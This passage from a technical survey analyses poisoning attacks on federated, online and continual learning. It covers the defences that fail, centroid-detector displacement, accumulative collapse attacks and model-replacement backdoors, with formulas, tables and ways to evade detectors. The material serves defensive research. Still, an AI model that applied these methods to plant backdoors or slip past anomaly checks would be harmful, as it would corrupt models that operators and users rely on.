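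Light trimming can make the attack easier to hide. For cmd.exe and cabarc.exe, the poisoned count fell from about 2.7 million with no defence to about 216,000 with 10% trimming, and the pair still reached category 1. A smaller count is presumably enough because trimming removes the largest honest counts of common pairs, which reduces the parent and child counts the attacker has to overcome.

Giving every client equal weight, by converting each client's counts into shares of that client's total, did little better. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, attributes the failure to the attack's small size, since the false launches add too little to the client's total for the conversion to scale them down much.

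The median did stop a single attacker. If three honest clients report a handful of launches and the attacker reports thousands, the attacker's figure is never the middle one. But the protection disappeared when the attacker used several clients and divided the false launches among them:

| Target pair | Honest clients reporting it | One attacker, 10% trimmed | One attacker, median | Five attackers, median | Ten attackers, median |
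|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmd.exe → cabarc.exe | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| services.exe → check_mk_agent.exe | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| KAPS.exe → conhost.exe | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Teams.exe → OUTLOOK.EXE | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ngentask.exe → WerFault.exe | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The last four columns show the pair's category after the attack. With five malicious clients, the median protected only the pair that five honest clients had reported, and with ten it protected none. Trimming 50% failed in the same way. Ten clients are 0.3% of the 3,149, and an attacker might acquire them by buying software licences. For a rare pair, the attacker needs to outnumber only the few honest clients that report it, so the median can fail even when most clients overall are honest.

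Even against one attacker, the defense succeeded only narrowly. Only one honest client reported ngentask.exe starting WerFault.exe, so the server had two counts, one honest and one false. The usual median of two numbers is halfway between them, which would have let a large false count through. The server apparently took the lower count instead, and it must also have taken the lower of the two middle counts when there were five honest counts and five false ones for Teams.exe and OUTLOOK.EXE.

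None of these rules helped much against the attack that lowers the thresholds. A single attacker could still move most of the targets to category 4. This attack mostly uses pairs that no honest client reports, so the attacker's count is the only one and therefore the median.

The median also does harm when nobody is attacking. Marchal and colleagues compared the global table it produces with the ordinary one, for pairs that either table placed in category 1 or 2. The category changed by 0.92 on average, and by as much as 5 for some pairs. A poisoner wants to move a pair from category 6 to category 1, and the median could do that without any attack.

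They concluded that it is better to find and discard suspicious client tables before adding up the rest. For each category from 2 to 10, their method calculates what share of a client's launches falls into the category and what share belongs to the category's most frequent pair. It learns the normal range of these 18 figures from honest tables and rejects tables outside it. In the tests on each of the five pairs, it caught all 1,000 poisoned tables. When the attacker spread the extra launches over as many as 50 clients, the method missed at most one table.

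The tests with extra launches used a sensitive setting that also rejects 6.1% of honest tables. Marchal and colleagues chose a less sensitive setting for a three-month trial on more than 40,000 tables a day, and it rejected only 0.05% to 0.2% of them. In an earlier comparison of methods, that setting had caught 99.5% of 4,500 poisoned tables.

The attackers in these tests also did not try to stay within the normal range. A strong adversary could try, because the 18 figures depend on thresholds that the adversary can work out from the global table. In the invented example, 66 false launches would make up 0.07% of an average client's table, but only about 0.001% of a table as large as the busiest client's. In the honest tables that Marchal and colleagues examined, the most frequent pair in category 6 also typically made up about 0.001%. An attacker who controlled a very busy machine and knew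 that 66 launches were enough might therefore get past the check, while one who guessed 10,000 would stand out even on that machine.

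## What each level of knowledge allows when a server trains online on collected data

Under data aggregation, a contributor can send the server only examples, so an attacker can use knowledge of the model only to choose which examples to send. For most models, nobody knows exactly what the best choice is, though one simple detector is an exception.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that learns what normal activity looks like by averaging it. The detector represents each new item, such as a request to a web server, as a point and measures its distance from the centre, which is the mean of earlier points. If the distance is at most $r$, the detector accepts the item as normal and includes it in the mean. Otherwise it flags the item as an anomaly and doesn't learn from it. The attacker has an item that the detector would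 flag, such as an exploit, and wants to move the centre towards it until the detector accepts it. They can add new items but can't alter old ones.

### How far one point moves the centre

Suppose the detector has learned from $n$ points, its centre is $c$, and the attacker sends a point $x$ that it accepts. The new centre is

$$c' = \frac{nc + x}{n+1} = c + \frac{x - c}{n+1}$$

The further $x$ is from the centre, the further the centre moves towards it. Since the detector accepts nothing beyond $r$, the attacker's best point lies at distance $r$ from the centre, in the direction of the exploit. This point moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$, or roughly $r/n$. An attacker who knows $c$ and $r$ can calculate it without sending anything first.

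Each accepted point also makes the next one less effective, because the mean then covers one more point. After $i$ points, the total displacement is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i}\right) \le r \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each fraction $1/(n+k)$ is smaller than the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n+k-1$ and $n+k$. Those areas add up to $\ln(n+i) - \ln(n)$. With $n = 1{,}000$, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,718 points, and a second radius takes about another 4,671.

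This growth, which makes the detector look safe, occurs only if the detector never discards old points. Kloft and Laskov object that such a detector can't adapt when normal traffic changes, which is the reason for training online. If the detector averages over a fixed number of points and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives, every attack point moves the centre by $r/n$, however many came before it.

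| Displacement | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed with a fixed window of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

The first row is the realistic case. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of exploits against a detector trained on real web requests, and the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, keeping all the data barely slows the attacker.

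What the attacker needs to know also depends on which stored point the detector drops when a new one arrives. If it drops the oldest point or a random one, knowing the centre and the radius is enough. If it drops the stored point most similar to the new one, the attacker has to know every stored point to work out which one to push out. In the tests on web requests, an attacker with that knowledge moved the centre about half as fast as the table suggests for a fixed window, but never had to overwrite more than 35% of the training points.

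A better protection is the presence of honest traffic. Suppose the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the points, and the honest points are centred on the original position. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, an attack point pushes it forward by $1/n$ radii, and an honest point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

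$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, even with unlimited time. By this formula, the 20 kinds of exploit require between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for the exploit that needs 15.2%, and it succeeded with 16% of the traffic but failed with 14%. The attacker in this calculation knows the model perfectly, so the cap also applies to every attacker who knows less.

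The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points after the centre has moved. If it starts rejecting them, they pull the centre back less, and the attacker can move it further. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommend that the operator monitor these false alarms and switch learning off when they become too frequent.

### Finding the centre without being told

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the model precisely at every moment. They argue that this is easy to achieve, because an attacker who can eavesdrop on the protected application sees roughly the data that the detector learns from and can compute the mean without access to the model.

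An attacker who knows the boundary only roughly needs more points, because a point that lands just outside it achieves nothing. To be safe, the attacker might aim for $0.9r$. Moving the centre by one radius then takes 2,038 points instead of 1,718 if the detector keeps all its data, and 1,111 instead of 1,000 with a fixed window.

Suppose the attacker can't eavesdrop and sees only whether the detector accepts each item. If the data had one dimension, this would hardly matter. The attacker could start with an ordinary value that the detector accepts and the exploit, which it rejects, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the closest accepted and rejected values. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance. The boundary on that side is the point the attacker wants to send, so they don't need to know the centre and radius separately.

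With more dimensions, this search still finds a point on the boundary, but probably not the best one for the attack. A boundary point 45 degrees off the ideal direction moves the centre only 71% as far towards the exploit, and equally far sideways. To find the ideal direction, the attacker needs to locate the centre, which takes $d+1$ boundary points for a sphere in $d$ dimensions (three for a circle). Kloft and Laskov used 256 dimensions for web requests, so the attacker would need 257 boundary points, at ten probes each.

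If the detector also reveals each item's distance from the centre, the attacker can locate the centre by trilateration from 257 distances, then find the radius with about ten more probes.

| What the attacker sees | Probes before the first well-aimed point |
|---|---|
| The centre and the radius | 0 |
| Each item's distance from the centre | about 270 |
| Only "accepted" or "rejected" | about 2,570 |

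An attacker who sees only labels would therefore send far more probes than the 197 points the attack itself needs for the most distant exploit. These figures are idealised. In practice, the detector would learn from every probe it accepted, which would move the centre the attacker is trying to find, and every rejected probe might raise an alarm. The attacker also can't place probes freely, because most combinations of features aren't valid requests. Kloft and Laskov's attacker got around that by splicing together pieces of real requests, which again requires having seen the data.

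### Knowing the future stream

The centroid attacker does not need to know what honest data will arrive next, because the best point to inject depends only on the centre's current position. Future data could matter more for models trained by gradient steps, since it may undo or reinforce an earlier change.

The first studies of models trained online assumed an attacker with full knowledge. In Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 experiments, the learner was a logistic regression trained on a stream of 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream and its order, the model class, the training algorithm, the hyperparameters and any defence, and could modify a limited number of examples. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished a semi-online attack, which aims to spoil the final model, from a fully online one, which aims to do the most damage over the whole run. In their setup, both attackers know the stream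 in advance and differ only in their goal.

The best of these attacks did more harm than one designed for a fixed dataset, which ignored the order of the examples. Which examples the attacker altered depended on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate stayed constant or fell slowly, the semi-online attacker mostly altered examples near the end of the stream, because little honest data came afterwards to undo the damage. When it fell quickly, the attacker altered examples near the start. Under that schedule the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so for a gradient of the same size, the 400th example moves the parameters only 1/400 as far as the first. An attacker who knew the stream but not the schedule could easily have used all their allowed changes at the wrong end.

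*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, which Wang and Chaudhuri wrote with Somesh Jha a year later, tested the same defences against two attackers. The powerful semi-online attacker again knows the whole stream, while the weaker fully online attacker knows only the part that has arrived so far.

One of the defences rejects examples whose numerical values are too large overall. It is nearly useless against the powerful attacker, who calculates the difference between the current parameters and the ones they want, then sends examples that point in that direction. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If each example removed a tenth of the remaining distance, for instance, the attacker would need 44 examples to cover 99% of the distance and 88 to cover 99.99%.

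The strongest defence tested, Slab, draws a line between the average examples of the two classes and rejects any example that lies too far along this line from its own class average. Some settings provably prevent any attacker from reaching the target, however many examples they insert and however much they know. In the experiments, Slab could still provide this guarantee when set to keep 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

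The weaker attacker used the stronger attacker's methods. Whenever they could insert an example, they ran a semi-online attack from the current parameters, which required no knowledge of future clean data. When they controlled a tenth of the stream, they had little success on a simple medical dataset with nine features. On film reviews, when the defence was weak, they caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. Slab was again the best defence.

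Two constructed cases in the same study help explain the difference between datasets. They show that attackers with the same knowledge of the model can do much more damage when the task is harder to learn. In both, the attacker may insert one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the only defence is a limit on size. If the data have one dimension and two possible values, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. If the data have 10,000 dimensions and each clean example concerns only one of them, the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million. In the second case, about 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between two clean ones that concern the same dimension, and a single poisoned example can push many dimensions at once.

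These experiments don't isolate the value of knowing the future, because the weaker attacker also had a different goal and less control over where to insert examples.

### Looking one step ahead

*Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge, because it gives several attackers the same task and the same powers. Each attacker can shift the labels of incoming data towards false ones. The attackers' cost function combines the size of these shifts with the distance between the current model and the model they want, so a lower value means a more effective attack.

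| Attacker | Uses the current parameters | Knows how the learner updates | Knows future data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | yes | no | highest |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | no | no | second highest |
| Greedy | yes | yes | no | second lowest |
| Clairvoyant | yes | yes | yes | lowest |

The constant attacker chooses the size of its shift beforehand by simulation and applies the same shift at every step. The reinforcement-learning attacker sees the parameters but has to learn by trial and error how its actions affect them. The greedy attacker considers only the next training step, but it did almost as well as the clairvoyant attacker, which had the entire future data stream. On the same data, the greedy and clairvoyant attackers chose similar shifts, and the model followed almost the same path under both.

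The greedy attacker does so well because it accounts for effects beyond the next step. An altered label keeps influencing the model until training on later examples removes that effect, so the attacker multiplies the benefit at the next step by a fixed weight. In the linear experiments, with ten inputs and a learning rate of 0.2, the theoretical weight is 10/0.2 = 50. The attacker can calculate the weight from the learning rate or tune it on past data. Without the weight, an attacker who looked one step ahead would undervalue every alteration and alter the labels too little.

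The current data matter as well. Let $C$ stand for how costly the attacker finds it to alter labels, and measure the result from 0, where the model still predicts the true labels, to 1, where it predicts the attacker's. For a linear model that trains on batches of $P$ examples, the greedy attacker moves the average model to

$$\frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}$$

With $C = 1$, that is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.50 for very large batches. The attacker does worse with large batches because they must apply the same shift to every example in the batch. If they can choose a separate shift for each example, they reach 0.75 at any batch size.

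The comparison with the clairvoyant attacker covers only two simple models, a linear model and a perceptron (a linear model whose output passes through a nonlinear function), both on artificial data. The clairvoyant attacker's calculation was too hard to carry out for a neural network. Every example in these streams also came from the same distribution, so past examples were an excellent guide to future ones. Knowing the future examples would presumably help an attacker more if the data changed with the seasons or the news.

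### Preparing a collapse

A greedy attacker pushes the model in the wrong direction at every step, so the model's accuracy declines gradually and an operator monitoring it can intervene. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that keeps accuracy roughly steady and then destroys it in a single update.

The method relies on an approximation for how one training step on a batch changes the model's loss, its average error, on other data:

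$$\text{new loss} \approx \text{old loss} - \beta \; g_{\text{other}} \cdot g_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the learning rate, and the two $g$ terms are the gradients on the other data and on the batch. Normally these gradients point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker picks one future batch, the trigger, and over many steps moves the parameters to a point where the dot product for this batch is strongly negative. Training on the trigger then makes the model much worse, even if every example in it is clean.

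The attacker needs the current parameters to plan each nudge, because they have to compute how both gradients change with the parameters. They also need to know the trigger batch in advance, which they could ensure by contributing it themselves.

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier that was already a modest one in 2021, after training it to an accuracy of 83.4% on CIFAR-10:

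| Setting | Attack | Accuracy before the last step | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected online | One poisoned batch | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Data collected online | Accumulation, then a poisoned batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Federated, updates limited in size | One poisoned update | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated, updates limited in size | Accumulation, then an honest batch | 82.1% | 27.7% |

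In the online rows, the attacker altered every image in every batch during the accumulation. When the attacker could alter only a tenth of each batch, the final step still caused a drop of about six points. Pang and colleagues also report a slightly larger drop of 12 points, but they obtained it by raising the momentum of the learner's optimiser, a training setting that a data contributor couldn't normally change.

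The attack was far more destructive in the federated setting, though the attacker followed the model just as closely in both settings. A federated attacker can send the update they have calculated, while a data poisoner has to find normal-looking images that produce a similar update. The federated attacker also has some extra knowledge, because the attack includes a way of cancelling out the honest clients' updates, which requires knowing them.

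Accumulation helped the attacker because the server limited the size of updates. Without a limit, a single poisoned update, scaled up enough, reduced accuracy to 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When the limit was a hundred times tighter than the one in the table, accuracy after the trigger stayed at 76.6% or more, but Pang and colleagues found that limits on update size also slow honest training.

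This attack is consistent with the greedy attacker's success in the label-shifting experiments because the two attackers have different goals. Planning ahead gains an attacker little if they want the model to stay wrong over the long run and nobody is monitoring its accuracy. But an attacker who wants one sudden failure before the operator can react has to plan for a particular batch, and must know that batch to do so.

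### The model against the stream

All these studies give the attacker a great deal of information about the model:

| Study | Parameters | Training algorithm and settings | Data stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kloft and Laskov | current | known | up to the present |
| Wang and Chaudhuri | all | known | complete |
| *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses*, powerful attacker | all | known | complete |
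| *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses*, weaker attacker | current | known | up to the present |
| *Attacks on Online Learners*, greedy attacker | current | known | up to the present |
| Pang and colleagues | current | known | up to the present, plus the trigger batch |

The last column varies across the studies, so they give a fair idea of how much knowing the future stream helps an attacker. It seems to help little if the attacker already has the current parameters, at least when the data don't change much and the attacker isn't aiming for a particular moment. The current parameters already reflect everything that has happened so far, and in a steady stream the attacker can treat the future data as an average.

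The first column hardly varies, and none of the attackers in the table is a weak adversary who can only send queries, so the value of knowing the parameters is much less certain. The best evidence is the constant attacker, who ignored the parameters and did worst of the four. However, that attacker also ignored the data they could see and never adjusted their plan. A weak adversary could use that data and adapt. For the centroid detector, knowing the parameters saves the attacker a few hundred or a few thousand probes, depending on what the detector reveals. For a neural network, a weak adversary might train a surrogate model to make up for the missing parameters.

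### Learners that move from one task to the next

Continual learning drops the assumption of a steady stream, because the model trains on one task and then on another with different data. It usually can't go back to the earlier data. Its main weakness is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the model learned from an old one. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the current task's data to damage the model's performance on an earlier task.

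An attacker who knows nothing about the model's parameters can still mount a crude attack by mislabeling examples from an old task and adding them to the training data for a new one. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) found that even small amounts of this data did far more damage to continual learners than to models trained on a fixed dataset. But the attacker needs data from the old task, and the added examples are comparatively easy to spot because they don't belong in the current task.

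PACOL is harder to detect than mislabelled examples from an old task. The attacker takes examples from the current task, keeps their labels correct and alters the inputs slightly so that their gradient is as close as possible to that of the mislabelled examples. Since training responds only to the gradient, the model forgets the old task as it would if trained on the mislabelled examples.

Matching gradients requires the parameters, and a small invented example shows how much depends on them. Take the model $f(x) = Gx$, with half the squared error as the loss, so that the gradient for an example is $(Gx - y)x$. The attacker believes that $G = 2$. The old-task example is $x = 1$ with the correct answer 2, which the attacker would like to replace with −2. This gives a gradient of 4. The current task includes $x = 1.5$ with the correct answer 3. If the attacker changes the input to 2.351 and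 leaves the answer alone, the gradient is also 4. (A real attack would have to make a smaller change.)

| Actual value of $G$ | Gradient from the mislabelled old example | Gradient from the altered current example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.5 |

A positive gradient makes training reduce $G$, which is what the attacker wants. If the attacker's estimate of $G$ is 5% too high, the stealthy attack becomes weaker. If the estimate is twice the true value, the stealthy attack pushes the model in the opposite direction, while the crude attack still works. Slightly outdated parameters would therefore be enough for an attack like PACOL, but a bad guess could make it useless or even helpful to the operator.

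In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) doubt that attackers have such access in practice. Of the six earlier attacks on continual learners they compare, four assume access to the model, four assume access to the data of several tasks, and only one assumes neither. They study an attacker who supplies the data for a single task and knows nothing about the model, the other tasks or when the server will use the data. In this report's terms, this is a no-box adversary.

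This attacker cannot compute a gradient, so they apply standard image distortions such as blur and keep the labels correct. In the simplest version, they distort images from every class. In another, called a bait, they distort images from only half of the classes, so that the model learns to tell classes apart by the distortion and relies less on what the pictures show.

Pawlak and colleagues tested these attacks on small image classifiers that learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, or CIFAR-100 as six tasks. When they trained a model on all of CIFAR-10 at once, distorting the images of one task's classes did not affect the model's performance on the other classes. When the model learned the tasks in sequence, the same distortion harmed its performance on tasks learned both before and after the distorted one.

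The attacker makes up for knowing little about the model by controlling more of the training data. In continual learning, one supplier may provide everything the model sees for a while, whereas in ordinary training that supplier's data are a small part of the total and honest examples of other classes correct the model at the same time. The cap in the centroid example follows the same logic, since an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can barely move the centre, while one who supplies all of it can move the centre as far as they like.

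Pawlak and colleagues propose a defence that uses the division into tasks. The server saves a copy of the model before each task and afterwards measures how much the responses of its layers have changed. If the change builds up across the layers faster than it did for a task known to be clean, the server reverts to the saved copy.

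## What holding the parameters allows in federated learning

Attackers who send data to a server often can't see the model they are poisoning. In federated learning, researchers usually assume that they can, because of a short argument:

1. A client must receive the global model in order to train it.
2. The attacker controls a client.
3. Therefore the attacker holds the parameters.

The argument is mostly sound, because the standard protocol gives every selected client a usable copy of the parameters, though some systems hide them from clients. The copy may be out of date, and an attacker who controls a client's data may not be able to read what the server sends to that client.

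### How often the model arrives

Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round. The more clients an attacker controls, the more often at least one of them receives the current model:

| Clients the attacker controls | Rounds in which the attacker receives the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 36 | 99% |

With one client, the attacker waits ten rounds on average between copies of the model. The wait is much longer in a large system. In one that Shejwalkar and colleagues simulate, the server selects 50 of 34,000 clients each round. An attacker with three of those clients would receive the model about once every 227 rounds, and would need around 470 to receive it in half of all rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore think that following a phone-based model closely would take an impractical number of devices.

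Infrequent access matters less than these figures suggest, because an attacker who alters updates has the current parameters in every round when they can send one. Some attacks require a lot of computation, though, and Chen and colleagues point out that a malicious client that takes too long may miss the deadline for uploading its update. The attacker might therefore choose to save time by computing most of the update from an older copy, at the risk that the model has since changed.

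### What it takes to read the model

Reading the parameters takes much more control over a phone than corrupting its data does. The attacker has to access the training software's memory, for instance with malware. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a suitable phone at about $25, and the attacker then has to disable its built-in protections. The attacker could instead pay for access to a network of infected devices or compromise a popular app. In each case, the attacker must also avoid Android's checks for tampered devices and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. At $25 each, phones equal to 0.01% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would cost $2.5 million. Some earlier attack papers assumed control of 25% of clients, which would cost more than $6 billion.

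Researchers disagree about what a data poisoner knows. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat this attacker as no-box, while *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the same kind of attacker as white-box. Bi, Li and colleagues trained federated detectors for SMS spam and Android malware and tested them against data poisoning and model poisoning.

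| | Shejwalkar and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What a data poisoner knows about the model | nothing, or only the architecture | architecture, parameters and outputs |
| Reason | poisoning data doesn't require breaking into the device | an attacker can easily infer the model from updates or local training |
| Does the attacker know the aggregation rule? | yes | no |
| Realistic share of clients for data poisoning | up to 0.1% | up to 5% |
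| Realistic share of clients for model poisoning | up to 0.01% | up to 1% |

The no-box view seems better justified for the attacker both groups describe. Bi and colleagues assume a data poisoner has either no direct access to the poisoned clients or too little for the clients to cooperate. Such an attacker would struggle to observe local training. The white-box view fits someone who owns the phone and can break into it, but that person could usually alter the updates too.

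### Label flipping

The disagreement did not affect the experiments of Bi and colleagues, because their data poisoner swaps the two labels, marking spam as legitimate and legitimate messages as spam. Each message has only one possible wrong label, so knowing the parameters would not help the attacker choose a label.

Shejwalkar and colleagues test two versions of label flipping on tasks with 10 to 100 classes. The static version is the label reversal described earlier. In the dynamic version, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the compromised clients' data and gives each example the label that the surrogate considers least likely. Their no-box attacker therefore makes more use of a model than Bi and colleagues' white-box attacker does. Which version did more damage depended on the dataset.

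Label flipping works without knowledge of the parameters because the client's own software computes the update. The attacker only has to change the labels stored on the device. When the server selects the client, the training software loads the current model, calculates the gradient on those labels and sends a properly formed update. The update is based on the current model even if the attacker changed the labels months ago.

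### Model replacement

Most uses of the parameters require the attacker to write the update themselves. The best-known example is model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced. The attacker prepares a complete model $X$ with a backdoor in it and tries to make the server adopt it as the next global model. The server averages as follows:

$$G' = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i - G)$$

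Here $G$ is the current global model, $G'$ the next one, and $L_i$ the model that selected client $i$ has after local training. The total number of clients is $n$, and $\eta$ is the server learning rate. Honest clients pull in different directions, and as training settles down their changes roughly cancel out. The attacker can then ignore them, set $G'$ equal to $X$ and solve for the model to submit:

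$$L = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G) + G$$

With $G = 2$, $X = 5$ and $n/\eta = 10$, the attacker submits 32. That is a change of 30 from $G$, the same as client A's update in the three-client example. The attacker multiplies the intended change of 3 by 10 because averaging will divide it by 10, so the new model is 5.

Now suppose the attacker's copy is stale and has the value $G - d$. They submit $(n/\eta)(X - G + d) + G - d$, and the server arrives at

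$$G' = X + \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{n}\right)d$$

With a stale copy of 1.5, $d$ is 0.5 and the new model is 5.45. The attacker misses the target by slightly less than the error in their copy, because the server's averaging cancels the tenfold exaggeration.

This calculation assumes that clients submit whole models. In the procedure that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe, clients send the difference between their trained model and the one they received. The attacker then subtracts their own stale copy, so they miss by the full $d$ and the new model is 5.5. The table adds an attacker who has no copy and guesses 0, and a data poisoner whose examples make the training software move the local model to 5:

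| Attacker | Model submitted | New global model | Difference submitted | New global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the current copy (2.0) | 32 | 5.00 | 30 | 5.00 |
| Has a stale copy (1.5) | 36.5 | 5.45 | 35 | 5.50 |
| Has no copy, guesses 0 | 50 | 6.80 | 50 | 7.00 |
| Poisons data only | 5 | 2.30 | 3 | 2.30 |

The attackers in the first three rows can all submit any number, so their results differ because of what they know about the model. The data poisoner knows nothing about the model and gets a tenth of the way to the target, because the software sends an honest update without exaggerating it. If the other clients' updates stayed at zero and the server selected this client every round, the model would take about 18 rounds to get as close to 5 as the attacker with the stale copy gets it in one. In practice, honest clients would pull the model back during those rounds.

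The attacker also needs the factor $n/\eta$, and getting it wrong can cause a larger error than using a stale copy of the parameters. An attacker who has the right parameters but believes the factor is 20 when it is 10 ends up at 8. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the factor should start low, raise it each round and measure how well the backdoor works. A factor that is too low can still produce a good backdoor, so guessing low is fairly safe.

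The one-parameter example understates how much not knowing the parameters would hinder an attacker on a real network. When clients send differences, an attacker working from a stale copy leaves the server with $X + d$, where $X$ is the backdoored model and $d$ is the change in the global model since that copy. If $d$ covers only one or two rounds late in training, $X + d$ probably behaves much like $X$. If the attacker has no copy and starts from a random network, $d$ is the difference between two unrelated sets of weights, and the result would almost certainly be useless. That would satisfy an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but a backdoor attacker needs the model to otherwise work, so knowing the parameters matters much more for backdoors than for general sabotage.

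### The early experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 10 of which the server selected each round. The attacker started from the current global model $G$ and trained it on batches of 64 images, 20 of them backdoor images such as green cars labelled as birds. The attacker used a lower learning rate than the honest clients, so that the resulting model $X$ stayed close to $G$ and remained good at the main task, and then multiplied the difference $X - G$ by 100.

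One malicious client introduced a backdoor in a single round. The backdoor worked almost 100% of the time immediately afterwards, and accuracy on the main task didn't fall. Data poisoning alone failed to do this in one round.

When the attacker could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On the word-prediction task, the comparison is less certain than the fifty-to-one ratio quoted earlier suggests, because the paper's introduction says data poisoning needed 400 of 80,000 clients, but the results section gives 2.5%, which would be 2,000.

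Both ratios mostly reflect the attacker's capability rather than its knowledge. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give their attacker full control of the compromised clients in both cases, so the data poisoner could also have read the model, but it didn't multiply its update.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tried a similar attack with a single malicious client. In their main example, ten clients took part in every round, and the attacker wanted the model to mistake one picture of a sandal for a sneaker. The attacker trained the current model to make this mistake and multiplied the resulting update by ten. After the third round, the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer, but it still learned the rest of the task.

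The attacker knew the model at the start of each round but not the other clients' updates, which it ignored. Knowing the model was enough for the attack to work, though a server that tested each update separately could have detected it, because the attacker's own model was much less accurate than the global one. The experiment also let the attacker control a tenth of all clients and take part in every round, which later researchers criticised as unrealistic.

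### Informed and uninformed attackers at realistic scale

Shejwalkar and colleagues aimed to replace such assumptions with realistic ones. They compared a no-box data poisoner with a white-box model poisoner who controls a tenth as many clients, and concluded that phone-based federated learning is highly robust even when the server simply averages the updates.

The accuracy figures given earlier for this comparison come from their paper's introduction, where the FEMNIST model loses 2 points to data poisoning and 10 to model poisoning. In their results section the order is reversed, and the model loses about 5 points to data poisoning and 2 to model poisoning. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets, so the FEMNIST results don't show which attacker was more dangerous.

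The white-box attacker starts from the current parameters and trains the model to increase its error on honest data. If the server simply averages the updates, the attacker then multiplies theirs by a large number, such as $10^{20}$. Once the server selects one such client, the model learns nothing further.

The reported accuracy losses are nevertheless small, partly because of how Shejwalkar and colleagues measure them. They compare the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. If the server first selects a malicious client in round 300, the best model from the first 299 rounds still counts.

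In the FEMNIST experiment, 0.01% of the 34,000 clients is about three, and training lasts 500 rounds. The server would select at least one of the three in about 89% of such runs, and would do so within the first 157 rounds in half of all runs. A small loss on this measure means that the model had already learned most of what it could before the attack, but the final model may still be ruined. An operator who releases the last version might therefore release a ruined model, while one who kept and tested earlier versions could go back to a good one.

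The other two datasets are harder to interpret. In this study, 0.01% is a tenth of a client for CIFAR10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client for Purchase, which has 5,000. The paper doesn't explain how to simulate a fraction of a client.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested the trimmed mean and two other defences: norm-bounding, which scales down any update above a fixed size, and Multi-krum, which keeps only updates that lie close to one another.

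At the realistic percentages, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset with any of these defences. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, Shejwalkar and colleagues gave a white-box attacker 0.1% of the clients, ten times the realistic share. Multi-krum and the trimmed mean fully withstood the attack, and accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding.

Norm-bounding also takes the least computation of the three. Multi-krum's computation grows with the square of the number of selected clients, which can be in the thousands. The extra computation does not reliably give more protection, since on FEMNIST, with 10% of clients compromised, the attacks did more damage against the trimmed mean than against norm-bounding.

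An operator can also hinder data poisoners by limiting how many examples each client may use, as Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. Their strongest label-flipping attacks gave each malicious FEMNIST client 20,000 poisoned examples, while an ordinary client has about 20. In a separate test, they found that label flipping had negligible effects on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 with up to 1% of clients compromised, even when each malicious client had 1,000 times the average amount of data. They had reported a five-point loss on FEMNIST with roughly the same amount, so the two-point figure may be more accurate.

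For systems shared by banks or hospitals, they tested only data poisoning, in which customers or patients give false data to their institution. It had no noticeable effect, even with plain averaging. They left out model poisoning because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay there, or persuade one to breach its contract. Their reasoning is sound as an estimate of likelihood, but it excludes the clients with the best view of the model.

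### Which part is knowledge

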